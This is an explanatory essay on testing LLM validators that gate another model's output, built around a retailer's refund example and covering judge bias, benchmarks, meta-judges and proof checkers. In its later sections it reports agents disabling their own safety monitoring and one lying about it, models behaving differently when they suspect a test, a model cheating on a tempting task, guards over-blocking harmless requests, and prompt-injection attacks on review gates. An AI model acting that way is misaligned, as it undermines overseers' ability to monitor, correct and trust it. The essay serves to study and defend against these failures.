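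The hashtag rule also showed why more grading doesn't always help. Two participants had the same criterion and received the same program, which looked for the # character. One wanted the name "Nike" in the output without the symbol, so the program matched that person's grades. The other didn't want the name at all, and more grades couldn't correct the mismatch because all the candidate programs interpreted the rule the same way.

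Shankar and colleagues compare their participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme after seeing students' mistakes. They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new generator or prompt would produce different outputs. But the study involved only nine people in short sessions, and most worked on a task someone else had chosen. A retailer that has applied its refund policy for years may have more settled criteria.

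Changing a criterion doesn't always improve it. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. A developer can guard against the second possibility by writing down the reason for each change and asking someone who hasn't been grading whether the reason makes sense.

*EvalAssist* (2025) later adopted the idea of refining criteria on examples. It describes a program in which users test and revise criteria until they are confident in them, then apply them to a larger dataset. This process assumes that the criteria become stable enough to use, which Shankar and colleagues had questioned. The description provides no new measurement of how often criteria change.

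In tests on dialogue ratings, Choi and colleagues found that more detailed criteria made a judge's scores steadier when the wording of the prompt changed. Commey recommends replacing a vague question, such as which of two responses is better, with separate questions about accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness. Separate questions make the verdict easier to audit, but a judge could answer all four consistently and still wrongly approve charging a customer for returning faulty headphones.

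### Fixed categories and written policies

If the standard keeps changing, a validator that reads its policy at run time is a better fit than a trained guard model, which often covers only a fixed set of risks, such as privacy violations or toxic language.

A fixed list can also conflict with the developer's own rules. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a creative-writing assistant behind a guard trained to be cautious, which blocks requests that the developer allows. In the paper's tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 96 percent of harmful inputs but also 43 percent of harmless ones. Another guard, WildGuard, flagged 89 percent of harmful inputs and 8 percent of harmless ones. Some of Llama Guard's apparent false alarms may be correct under its own definitions of harm, which differ from those used to label the test inputs.

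Huang and colleagues propose a guard that attaches a warning to the user's request instead of blocking anything. The generator then answers under its developer's rules. This avoids some needless refusals, but it leaves the final decision to the generator, so it offers little protection when the generator can't be trusted.

OpenAI's policy-reading model, gpt-oss-safeguard, uses a method that OpenAI developed for an internal validator called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. When OpenAI releases a new product, it often starts with a strict policy and adjusts the policy after seeing how people use the product. The validator's reasoning takes a lot of computing, as much as 16 percent of the total in some recent launches.

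A model that reads a policy may still misapply it. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which models received several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. Safety Reasoner did this for 52.2 percent of texts, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard for 46.3 percent, and the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking for 43.2 percent. OpenAI made the larger gpt-oss-safeguard from a model that scored 32.5 percent, so training specifically on policies helped considerably.

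The validator's written reasoning can help a developer find a rule that the validator misread, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning may describe a different policy from the one in the prompt. A developer should therefore check any rule it mentions against the policy in the prompt.

### SafePyramid

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability on a larger scale, with 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots in areas such as fraud, privacy and academic integrity. Each conversation comes with three versions of a policy. The validator must list every rule the conversation breaks, and a case counts as an exact match only if the list has no omissions or extra rules.

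At L0, the easiest level, each policy has about 16 rules that can be judged separately. Some are decoys that concern the same topic but don't apply. L1 adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. An exception can excuse something that another rule forbids, as "no fee for faulty items" would for the headphones. A condition can add a requirement, such as a photograph of the fault. L2 keeps the same kind of structure but uses invented terms that the policy defines, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety rules.

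The researchers tested validators on the whole policy at once and, for some models, on one rule at a time. These are the shares of exact matches:

| Validator | L0: separate rules | L1: exceptions and conditions | L2: invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
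| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores understate how well the models judge a single rule, because one mistake among 16 or more verdicts prevents a match. GPT-5.5's reported error rates imply that it misjudged about 0.6 of the 16 rules per conversation at L0, one of 29 at L1, and two or three of 33 at L2. A refund gate may only need to detect whether a draft breaks any rule. The benchmark doesn't measure that ability directly, and its conversations break about six rules each on average, so it provides little evidence of how often a validator would reject a fully compliant reply.

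When the rules interacted, gpt-oss-safeguard did much better judging one rule at a time. For this test, the researchers had already gathered the parts of the policy relevant to each rule, so the model didn't have to search for exceptions. GPT-5.5 also improved at L1 but did slightly worse at L0. A developer whose policy has many exceptions could prepare it the same way, but the validator would have to give a separate verdict for every rule.

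Many mistakes at L0 came from matching keywords. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement the chatbot had denied or attributed to someone else as the chatbot's own view. A refund validator with this fault might flag "we can't refund the full €120" as a promise of €120. At L1, models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, even when the rest of the conversation ruled it out. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason helped with exceptions and invented terms but made little difference with separate rules.

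The labels came from three language models, which voted on each rule after answering a checklist of yes-or-no questions and citing evidence. Experts who reviewed random samples agreed with the models more than 90 percent of the time. If 1 percent of the rule labels were wrong, and the errors were independent, a perfect validator would match the labels exactly in only about 85 percent of cases at L0 and 72 percent at L2. The tests also predate GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, so current models may do better.

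### When qualified people disagree

Some drafts have no single right verdict. Suppose a reply promises a refund "in a few days", but the policy allows up to ten working days. One employee might pass the draft and another might reject it, and each may admit the other has a point.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied cases in which a person could consider more than one verdict correct. Most tests of validators force each person to choose one verdict and then treat the majority's choice as the right answer, which discards information about why people disagreed. If half the staff pass a draft and half reject it, each half may be certain, or everyone may consider both verdicts reasonable and be choosing at random. In the first case someone has to settle a dispute about the policy, while in the second the rule is probably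 vague.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that single labels can reveal which verdicts people consider reasonable only if the form has an answer for every combination of reasonable verdicts. A yes-or-no question would need a "maybe" option and an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. If the form doesn't have these options, the developer can instead let people select every verdict they would accept.

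The choice of labels can change which validator looks best. Here is an invented comparison on 100 drafts, where staff who have to choose give arguable drafts the benefit of the doubt:

| Drafts | Staff's single label | Validator A | Validator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 clearly acceptable | Pass | Passes 60 | Passes 60 |
| 10 clearly wrong | Reject | Rejects 6 | Rejects 10 |
| 30 arguable | Pass | Passes 30 | Passes 10 |
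| Matches the single label | – | 96% | 80% |
| Gives a verdict staff consider reasonable | – | 96% | 100% |

Validator A looks much better than B when each draft has a single label, even though A misses four clearly wrong drafts and B misses none. All of B's apparent errors are on drafts that staff could reasonably have rejected. If the retailer wants arguable drafts to go out, it should say so in the policy. Passing them would then be the only correct verdict, and B's 20 rejections would be real errors.

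Guerdan and colleagues use a finer measure than the one in the last row of this table. For each item, they calculate the share of people who would accept each verdict and the share of the judge's repeated answers that accept it. They add up the squared differences between these shares for each item, then average the totals over all items. If 80 percent of people would accept "pass" and 50 percent would accept "reject", and the judge's shares are 90 and 40 percent, the item's total is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. The shares can add up to more than 100 percent because one person may accept both verdicts.

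In tests of nine models on 11 rating tasks, judges chosen for their agreement with single labels performed as much as 31 percent worse than those chosen with the new measure. An earlier version tested eight models. When they rated whether online comments were toxic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by agreement with single labels, but Mistral Small ranked first by agreement with the sets of acceptable verdicts. Claude's decisions to allow or remove comments matched people's 30 percent less well than Mistral Small's did.

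The size of that reversal depends on an assumption about which other verdicts people would have accepted. Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate this because the existing datasets contained only single labels from people. They tried a range of values based on how the models behaved. When they assumed that few people would have accepted a second verdict, some measures based on single labels worked nearly as well, provided they compared the full spread of labels and not just the majority. On some tasks the best judge was the same either way.

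A team that already has single labels can still use them. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of answer for 100 items recovered most of the benefit. Marking every acceptable verdict takes more thought than choosing one, so the retailer might reserve it for drafts on which its staff disagree.

### From a written policy to a tested validator

The retailer can begin by splitting its refund policy into questions with yes-or-no answers and deciding how to check each one:

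| Question | Checked by |
|---|---|
| Did the customer ask within 30 days? | Program, using the order record |
| Did the customer report a fault? | Model, using the conversation |
| Is the approved amount right, given the item's condition? | Program |
| Does the reply promise that amount and no other? | Model |
| Does the reply promise anything else the policy doesn't allow? | Model |

EvalGen's users preferred programs for checking counts and formats, and models for less exact criteria. The validator should quote the words that support each answer, so that staff can see where it went wrong.

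Yes-or-no questions also avoid some of the problems with scores. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, gave models written scales for rating the severity of failures in coding sessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to rate failures as more severe than Claude's Sonnet and Opus models did, so the number of alerts from a rule such as "alert someone at 7 out of 10" would depend on the model. Models can also differ in strictness on yes-or-no questions, but the retailer can see which question causes the difference.

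Next, staff should collect borderline cases. One EvalGen user thought everyone should have to look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. The retailer can take real drafts that caused complaints or arguments and change one fact at a time, such as whether the customer writes on day 30 or day 31, or whether the opened headphones are working or faulty. If the change alters the correct verdict but not the validator's, the retailer knows which question to examine.

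Two employees should label each case separately, without seeing the validator's answers. When they disagree with each other or with the validator, a colleague can check what the written policy requires. If the policy is clear and the validator misapplied it, the retailer can reword the question, supply missing information or try another model. If the policy is clear but produces a result nobody wants, it needs an exception. If the policy supports both verdicts, the person responsible for it should choose one or record that either is acceptable.

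Each revision to the policy can make old labels wrong. Once the policy exempts faulty goods, every earlier draft about a faulty item needs a new label, or the reference labels will mix two standards. Recording the policy's version number with each label makes those drafts easier to find. The retailer should also collect new borderline examples when it changes the generator or adds a product line, because either will bring unfamiliar cases.

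Because the team has fitted the policy and the prompt to the borderline cases, the final test needs a fresh random sample of drafts. People who didn't write the revisions can judge whether they would send each draft and whether the policy allows it. Suppose those two judgments differ on 12 of 200 drafts, while the validator's verdict differs from the staff's reading of the policy on only three. The retailer would then gain more from rewriting the policy than from buying a better model.

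## Can the validator be trusted to judge impartially?

A validator can read the refund policy correctly and still apply it more leniently to some drafts than to others. The bias researchers have studied most is self-preference, in which a model rates its own output, or that of a related model, higher than its quality warrants. If the retailer's generator and validator come from the same company, self-preference could cause the validator to let through some errors it should catch.

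### Favouritism or better answers?

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, trace the early research on self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output. In 2023 Koo and colleagues listed it among several biases of model judges. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more when comparing two answers. That correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, because a model may write in the style it rates highly and so prefer its own answers without recognising them.

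A model that writes better answers than other models should also rate its own answers higher, so a gap in scores does not by itself show bias. In *Play Favorites* (2025), judges gave nearly all answers between 0.90 and 1.0, and some, such as Claude v2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, seemed to score their own answers above those of other models. Human scores for the same answers are needed to tell whether those higher scores were deserved.

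*Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted "gold" score from the score a judge gives its own answer. If a judge gives itself 9 and the gold score is 8, the difference is 1 point. But a judge might score every model's answers a point too high, so a fair test also has to measure how much it overrates other models' answers.

### Twelve judges and their own mistakes

Pombal and colleagues built such a test from tasks that a program can mark. They used 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests. Twelve models did the tasks, then judged whether their own and one another's outputs followed a given instruction or would pass a given test.

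The researchers looked only at requirements that an output had failed, and counted how often a judge marked them as met, which is its miss rate. They then calculated:

self-preference ratio = miss rate on the judge's own failures / average miss rate on unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and dividing by the miss rate for other models removes the effect of general leniency. These are the results for seven of the judges:

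| Judge | Accuracy on code | Ratio on code | Ratio on instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91% | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 0.8 | 1.3 |

On code, eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5 is a very accurate judge and had a ratio of 20. The ratio can be this high because the judge misses so few of other models' failures. For example, a judge that missed 1 percent of other models' failures and 20 percent of its own would have a ratio of 20.

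GPT-5's failures might also be harder to spot, since a model that programs well makes fewer obvious mistakes. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had marked them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, so difficulty explains only part of the effect.

Even within a group, the cause may be correlated errors rather than favouritism, since GPT-5 could misunderstand a problem in the same way when writing a program and when judging it. The results on instructions fit this explanation, because an instruction such as "no commas" is hard to misunderstand and the ratios there were much closer to 1. Eleven of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly so. A gate would let the bad output through in either case, but if the cause is correlated errors, hiding the author's name from the validator would not fix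 the problem.

Self-preference was also much stronger when judges chose between two outputs than when they checked one output against a list of requirements or gave it a single score. The retailer's yes-or-no questions are therefore among the safer formats. But asking such questions one at a time produced slightly more self-preference than asking them all together, and giving models more reasoning effort didn't reduce it.

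### When there is no answer key

Pombal and colleagues then used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with written criteria, many of them subjective. Their reference was the majority verdict of five large judge models. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100 relative to this reference, Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9, and Llama 4 Maverick gave itself none. A few points can change how leading models rank.

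Some of Gemma 3 4B's advantage was unrelated to model family. The two larger models from its family overrated it by 3.1 and 4.4 points, but Qwen3 30B, from a different family, overrated it by 4.9. Probably either the reference panel undervalued Gemma 3 4B's answers or many judges favored its style.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also studies medical answers. It compares the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the rank the same answer gets from outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, even after the researchers accounted for the order of the answers and for generous scoring. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 percent of the bias, so the main cause seems to be a preference for certain content or style.

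These comparisons measure distance from other models' opinions. If GPT-5 has an unusual but correct view of a medical question, it will rank its own answer higher than the panel does and appear biased. Some judges underrate their own answers. *UDA* (2025), which also used other judges as the baseline, found bias ranging from +90 percent for one model to −38 percent for another.

### Relatives and pupils

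Self-preference can extend to models from the same company, but the evidence for this is weaker. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text. All favoured their own output, though GPT-4o did so only slightly. Among models based on Qwen, nine of the 12 pairings of a judge with a relative's output showed favour. If each pairing were equally likely to show favour or not, nine or more would do so about 7 percent of the time. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that judges favoured their own model family about as much as their own output, but the family calculation included each judge's assessment of its own answer.

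Two models can also be related through training data. Developers often train a smaller model on text written by a larger one, which teaches it some of the larger model's habits. According to Pombal and colleagues, *Preference Leakage* (Dawei Li and others, 2025) reported that judges can favour models trained on data the judges had produced. For example, if the retailer trained a cheap generator on Claude's replies and then used Claude as the validator, the two models might be closely related despite their different names.

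Training a small validator on the generator's text would create the same tie in the other direction. The validator might learn to treat the generator's habits as marks of a good reply, but Li's result concerns generators trained on a judge's data, so it doesn't show how strong this effect would be. Using models from two companies doesn't guarantee independence, because developers seldom disclose all of a model's training data. Pombal and colleagues say it is still an open question how to measure relatedness between models.

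### How a retailer could check for bias

The retailer can test for self-preference with two generators, A and B, and a validator from each one's family. Suppose staff have labelled the drafts, and the validators miss these shares of the wrong ones:

| | Wrong drafts by A | Wrong drafts by B |
|---|---|---|
| Validator A misses | 20% | 10% |
| Validator B misses | 12% | 12% |

Validator A misses errors from its own model family twice as often as errors from the other family. If its own family's errors were simply harder to spot, validator B would probably miss more of them too, but it misses 12 percent of the errors from each family. This suggests that validator A misses more of them because it is related to the model that made them, whether through bias toward its family's output or through shared misunderstandings.

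This test requires many labels. The retailer needs about 200 wrong drafts from each generator to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 20 and 10 percent. If 5 percent of drafts are wrong, staff would have to read about 4,000 random drafts per generator to find that many.

Choosing a validator is easier than proving that one is biased, because the retailer can compare several candidates on labelled drafts from its own generator. A validator related to the generator may still be the best choice if it is accurate enough to make up for its bias, but a catch rate measured on other companies' models could overstate how well it would perform on the retailer's drafts.

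A jury reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different families, the ratios fell and accuracy stayed the same or rose. Including good judges contributed more to this gain than mixing families did. They also found less bias after dropping requirements that judges often disagreed on, but a retailer can't drop a rule from its refund policy just because models apply it inconsistently.

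### When a model suspects a test

A validator may also behave differently in a test than in use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, discusses this problem for AI agents in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported this result in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

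A model can suspect it is being tested without acting differently, a distinction cheema (2026) makes in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic had reported that in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, signs of suspicion inside the model were linked to a choice it made, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

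One small experiment did find that a model cheated less when told its behaviour was being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt mentioned that the task measured agents' behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 percent. The comparison used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

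A validator with this habit would check drafts more carefully in tests than in live use. If the retailer's validator caught 90 percent of wrong drafts in a test but 80 percent in live use, 10 of every 50 wrong drafts would go out instead of the five the retailer expected. None of these experiments used a model as a validator, though, so the 96 percent figure is not evidence that validators inflate their scores. A validator also has fewer clues that it is being tested than an agent has, because it can receive the same prompt in a test as in live use.

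Test sets are often recognizable because they are too neat. Half the drafts may be wrong, the errors may be obvious, and the customers may all have invented names. Even if the model doesn't recognize the test, its scores can be misleading, because planted errors tend to be easier to catch than real ones. The retailer can avoid both problems by letting the validator judge live drafts as usual and only afterwards choosing which ones staff will label. The validator then can't tell which drafts staff will check when it judges them.

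The retailer could also run the same labelled drafts twice, once with the normal prompt and once with a note saying that this is a test. If the validator catches more errors with the note, its test scores are probably too high. If the results match, the scores could still be too high, because the model may have treated both runs as tests.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating a model's bad behaviour as important evidence even when its reasoning shows that it suspected a simulation. By the same logic, when a test of a validator looks artificial, a developer should still take the validator's failures seriously but give its successes less weight.

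### Text meant to sway the validator

People can write content that misleads a validator into approving something it should reject. A validator that reads customers' messages or web pages can encounter such content, and developers now test for it.

At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review denied 99.3 percent of synthetic cases in which outside text tried to steer the agent toward running hostile code, exposing secrets or uploading files. The rate fell to 90.2 percent when the cases included other kinds of damage, such as deleting data, although many of the additional misses were not very serious. In a similar exercise with Apollo Research, Anthropic strengthened the gate for auto mode, and the share of attacks missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic never saw some of the attacks behind that result, so the gate had not just learned particular examples. Anthropic warns that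 the attacks were built to find weaknesses and that 7 percent is not the miss rate on real traffic.

Attack success rates for the whole product can give the validator too much credit. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of the 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models running with auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against recent Claude models without a validator, so there were almost none left for it to stop. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0 percent of the time without a validator and 5.8 percent with Auto-review, which is much clearer evidence of a validator's effect. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since that test.

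### Keeping the validator out of reach

A generator that can change settings may disable its validator without persuading it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described two agents that had weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine coding work. Both had treated ordinary instructions as permission to do this, and one then falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation.

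A developer can take precautions without knowing the motive. The validator can run as a separate service, with instructions, settings and logs that the generator has no permission to edit. The software that sends replies should also block any reply without a recorded verdict, and alert someone if verdicts stop arriving.

### Does a validator need good intentions?

A language model that is biased, suspicious of tests and open to influence may still be able to guard another. One argument is that it needs to be trusted with only one small job, provided it sees only what that job requires and people check a sample of its verdicts. Trębacz and colleagues make part of this case. They argue that the agent's training pushes it to finish the user's task, so it may treat a permission check as one more obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether a proposed action should run, and this separate decision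 is easier to test and improve.

The reply works well for the refund desk, where the validator can pass or reject a draft but can't issue a refund, write to a customer or remember the previous case. The worst it can do is return a wrong verdict, and staff can estimate how often that happens without knowing whether the cause is carelessness, favouritism or something worse.

Narrowing a validator's task doesn't remove its bias. The requirements in Pombal and colleagues' experiment were very narrow, yet some judges were still more likely to miss failures in their own output. Restricting the validator's inputs to keep out misleading text can also keep out facts it needs. And a narrow validator does little against a generator that hides its aims. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, since a scheming model could make a harmful request look harmless or act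 outside what the reviewer checks.

The generator may also become harder to check while the validator stays the same. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that, in AISI's tests, many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Staff who keep sampling the validator's verdicts might notice its catch rate falling, but a single test before launch would not reveal this.

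Sampling catches common errors but often misses rare disasters. Suppose the validator wrongly passes 10 disastrous replies among 100,000, and staff read a random 1 percent of the total. They have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing any of the 10. To have a 95 percent chance, they would need to read about 26,000 replies, and all 10 would already have gone out. A mistaken promise of €120 costs the retailer €12, so it can wait to find out, but an engineer whose coding agent can delete a live database needs to know before the command runs.

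## Where can the chain of checkers end?

The retailer checks its generator's drafts with a validator, and it checks the validator against labels from its staff. But the staff make mistakes too, so someone could reasonably ask who checks them. Corrada-Emmanuel calls this problem an infinite monitoring chain. It can be written as an argument with four premises:

1. A developer should act on a validator's verdicts only if something has checked the validator.
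2. Checking a validator means judging whether its verdicts are right.
3. Anything that judges verdicts can be wrong, so it needs a checker of its own.
4. No checker can vouch for itself, and nobody has time for an endless series of checkers.

If all four premises are true, a developer should never act on a validator's verdicts. By the same reasoning, nobody should rely on an auditor or a thermometer, so at least one premise is probably too strong. To end the chain, a developer has to give up one of the premises and accept the drawbacks of doing so.

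### Models that judge judgments

A meta-judge receives the original request, the answer and the first validator's verdict, usually with the validator's reasons, and decides whether the verdict is sound. Silva and colleagues describe several designs in a January 2026 survey. Some use a group of models to score each judgment against written criteria, then discard judgments that score below a threshold. Others have one model read several validators' judgments and either pick the best or write a new one. The Meta-Rewarding training method uses a single model as generator, judge and meta-judge, and trains it on the judgments it rates higher.

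The reported gains are real but limited. Filtering out low-scoring judgments raised precision, the share of the remaining judgments that were correct, by more than 15 percent on JudgeBench. That experiment covered only 350 judgments, and someone still has to handle the discarded cases. Combining several judgments was about as consistent as using a strong single judge and modestly reduced order bias. Meta-Rewarding made a small Llama model's answers much better, but the model's judging improved less in later rounds. The model also gave high scores so often that many answers tied.

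Suppose the retailer's validator approves the €120 refund with the explanation that the policy allows returns within 30 days and the customer bought the headphones 20 days ago. Both statements are true, and the conclusion seems to follow. A meta-judge that only checks whether the explanation makes sense will approve it. To catch the missing restocking fee, the meta-judge has to check the draft against the policy and the order record, which makes it a second validator. A second validator helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's.

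Silva and colleagues similarly conclude that layers of models have limited value because the models share biases, and that meta-judging mostly checks internal consistency, not truth.

In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) shows that a model's judgments might be consistent without being correct. Yin devised a scale that classifies checking methods by where their standard comes from, then had four separate runs of a language model apply it to about 50 methods. The runs agreed well with one another (kappas of 0.77 to 0.84) but only moderately with Yin (0.43 to 0.55). Yin's classifications could be the wrong ones, since no independent people have tried the scale. But the agreement among the runs alone would have given no reason to suspect a problem.

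Meta-judging therefore refutes none of the four premises. It adds a link to the chain and requires at least one more model call per verdict. A defender could reply that the links get easier to check. Corrada-Emmanuel observes in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025) that a generator may write a long essay, while its judge only has to choose between "A", "B" and "tie". If every link removed half of the remaining mistakes, a developer could stop after a few links. But the developer would need evidence other than another model's opinion to know that the mistakes were disappearing.

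### Alarms that need no answer key

In September 2025 Corrada-Emmanuel proposed a test that uses only the pattern of agreement between validators, so nobody has to read the drafts they judged. Suppose two validators each pass or fail the same 100 drafts, and they disagree on 40. If every draft has one right verdict, exactly one validator is wrong on each of those 40. Together they made at least 40 mistakes, so at least one of them made 20 or more. They can't both be more than 80 percent accurate.

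In general, if two validators disagree on *D* of *Q* drafts, at least one of them has an accuracy no higher than:

1 − *D* / (2*Q*)

A developer who requires 85 percent accuracy from both validators can therefore set an alarm for more than 30 disagreements in 100 drafts. The alarm never goes off when both validators meet the requirement. It doesn't identify the one at fault, though, and it proves nothing about the drafts on which they agree. All of these cases would produce the same 40 disagreements:

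| Disputed drafts (40) | Other drafts (60) | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right on all 40 | Both right | 100% | 60% |
| Each right on 20 | Both right | 80% | 80% |
| B right on all 40 | Both right | 60% | 100% |
| Each right on 20 | Both wrong | 20% | 20% |

The method can work even when the developer has only each judge's totals. Corrada-Emmanuel uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench. The benchmark's creators chose answer A 5 times, answer B 10 times and a tie 10 times, while GPT-4 chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. The true totals are unknown, but there are only 351 possible combinations, so a program can try them all. For each combination, it checks whether both judges could have met a required accuracy on each of the three verdicts. If no combination allows this, at least one judge did not meet the required accuracy.

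Corrada-Emmanuel reports that any requirement above 46 percent would set off the alarm here, but the totals don't support that figure. If the right answers were 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties, both judges could have been right on at least two thirds of each kind. For example, GPT-4's 4 choices of A and the creators' 10 choices of B could all be correct. Only a requirement above two thirds would justify an alarm. The method is sound, but a developer using it should check the calculation on a small case first.

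An alarm shows only that no answer key exists under which every judge meets the requirement. A judge may be poor, or the test may be at fault because some drafts have no single right verdict, like the reply that promised a refund "in a few days". The same arithmetic applies to people. Human experts agreed on about 80 percent of MT-Bench comparisons. If two experts disagree on the other 20 percent, at least one of them must be wrong on at least 10 percent of all comparisons. Corrada-Emmanuel wants researchers to report a limit of this kind whenever they build an answer key from the votes of experts who disagree.

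These alarms can reveal a faulty validator without checking whether its verdicts are right, because counting disagreements is enough. They require a second validator to check the same drafts, and they can show that a validator is faulty but not that it is sound. They are also weak when errors are rare. Only 5 percent of the retailer's drafts are wrong, so two validators that passed every draft would each be 95 percent accurate and would never disagree.

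### Programs with fixed rules

In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle, a robot arm has to rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern. A short program can check a plan by following it one move at a time, confirming that each move is legal (for instance, the arm can't lift a block with another on top) and that the last move produces the required pattern.

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) compares two kinds of checker using a 2023 experiment on this puzzle. GPT-4 wrote valid plans for 40 of 100 problems on its first attempt. The total rose to 88 when the program checked each plan and GPT-4 revised it to fix the errors reported. In another version GPT-4 checked the plans itself, and 45 of the 100 final plans were invalid. GPT-4 accepted 38 of those 45, catching 16 percent, and rejected one of the 55 valid plans. A current model would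 probably do much better, but the program's accuracy doesn't depend on which model wrote the plan.

Fallible people made both checkers, but the program applies the same few rules to every plan. A person can therefore read the rules, test them on some legal and illegal moves, and rely on that inspection for all later plans. Nobody can read GPT-4's parameters in the same way, and its success on one set of plans doesn't guarantee that it will judge the next set correctly. The retailer's line of code that multiplies €120 by 0.9 is an even simpler exact checker.

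The chain can end at an exact checker. Such a checker can still be wrong, but people can finish inspecting it, so it doesn't need another checker that must be checked in turn.

Lean applies the idea to mathematics. It is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a presentation by the language's chief architect, describes a small trusted kernel, the part of the software that checks finished proofs. The kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules, even in a proof that runs to millions of lines and was written entirely by a language model, so a reader doesn't need to trust the model.

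The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) deny that this ends the chain. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, they argue that anyone who trusts a Lean proof must also trust the kernel, the compiler that turned the kernel's code into a working program, and the operating system it runs on. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 argument that inspecting a program isn't enough, because the tools used to inspect and compile it could be faulty too. They also say a reader must trust the language model's reasoning, but that goes too far, because the kernel would reject an invalid step whoever wrote it.

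The kernel itself did fail in the summer of 2026. A release note from Lean (2026), dated 28 July, describes a bug that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. DeMillo and Lipton point to a false, AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture that passed as verified. The conjecture, which mathematicians expect to be true, says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd.

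The false proof also passed nanoda, a separately written checker. DeMillo and Lipton blame blind spots that the two programs shared, but according to the release note, nanoda's bug was unrelated to the kernel's, and a single proof could exploit both. A second checker therefore protects well against accidents but less well against a person or AI system that searches each checker for a weakness.

An exact checker is also easier to repair than a language model. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a repost of the developer's account, Lean's team pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report. Anyone can now recheck old proofs with the corrected kernel. No one can fix a language model's tendency to overlook restocking fees as cleanly, or be sure afterwards that the fix worked in every case.

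Lean's users don't rely on one inspection either. In a June presentation, Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels written in different programming languages and notes that disagreements between them expose bugs. This works like Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm, except that people can trace a disagreement to a particular line of code. Lean's Kernel Arena tests the checkers on both invalid and valid proofs, and ranks them first by catch rate, the share of invalid proofs they reject.

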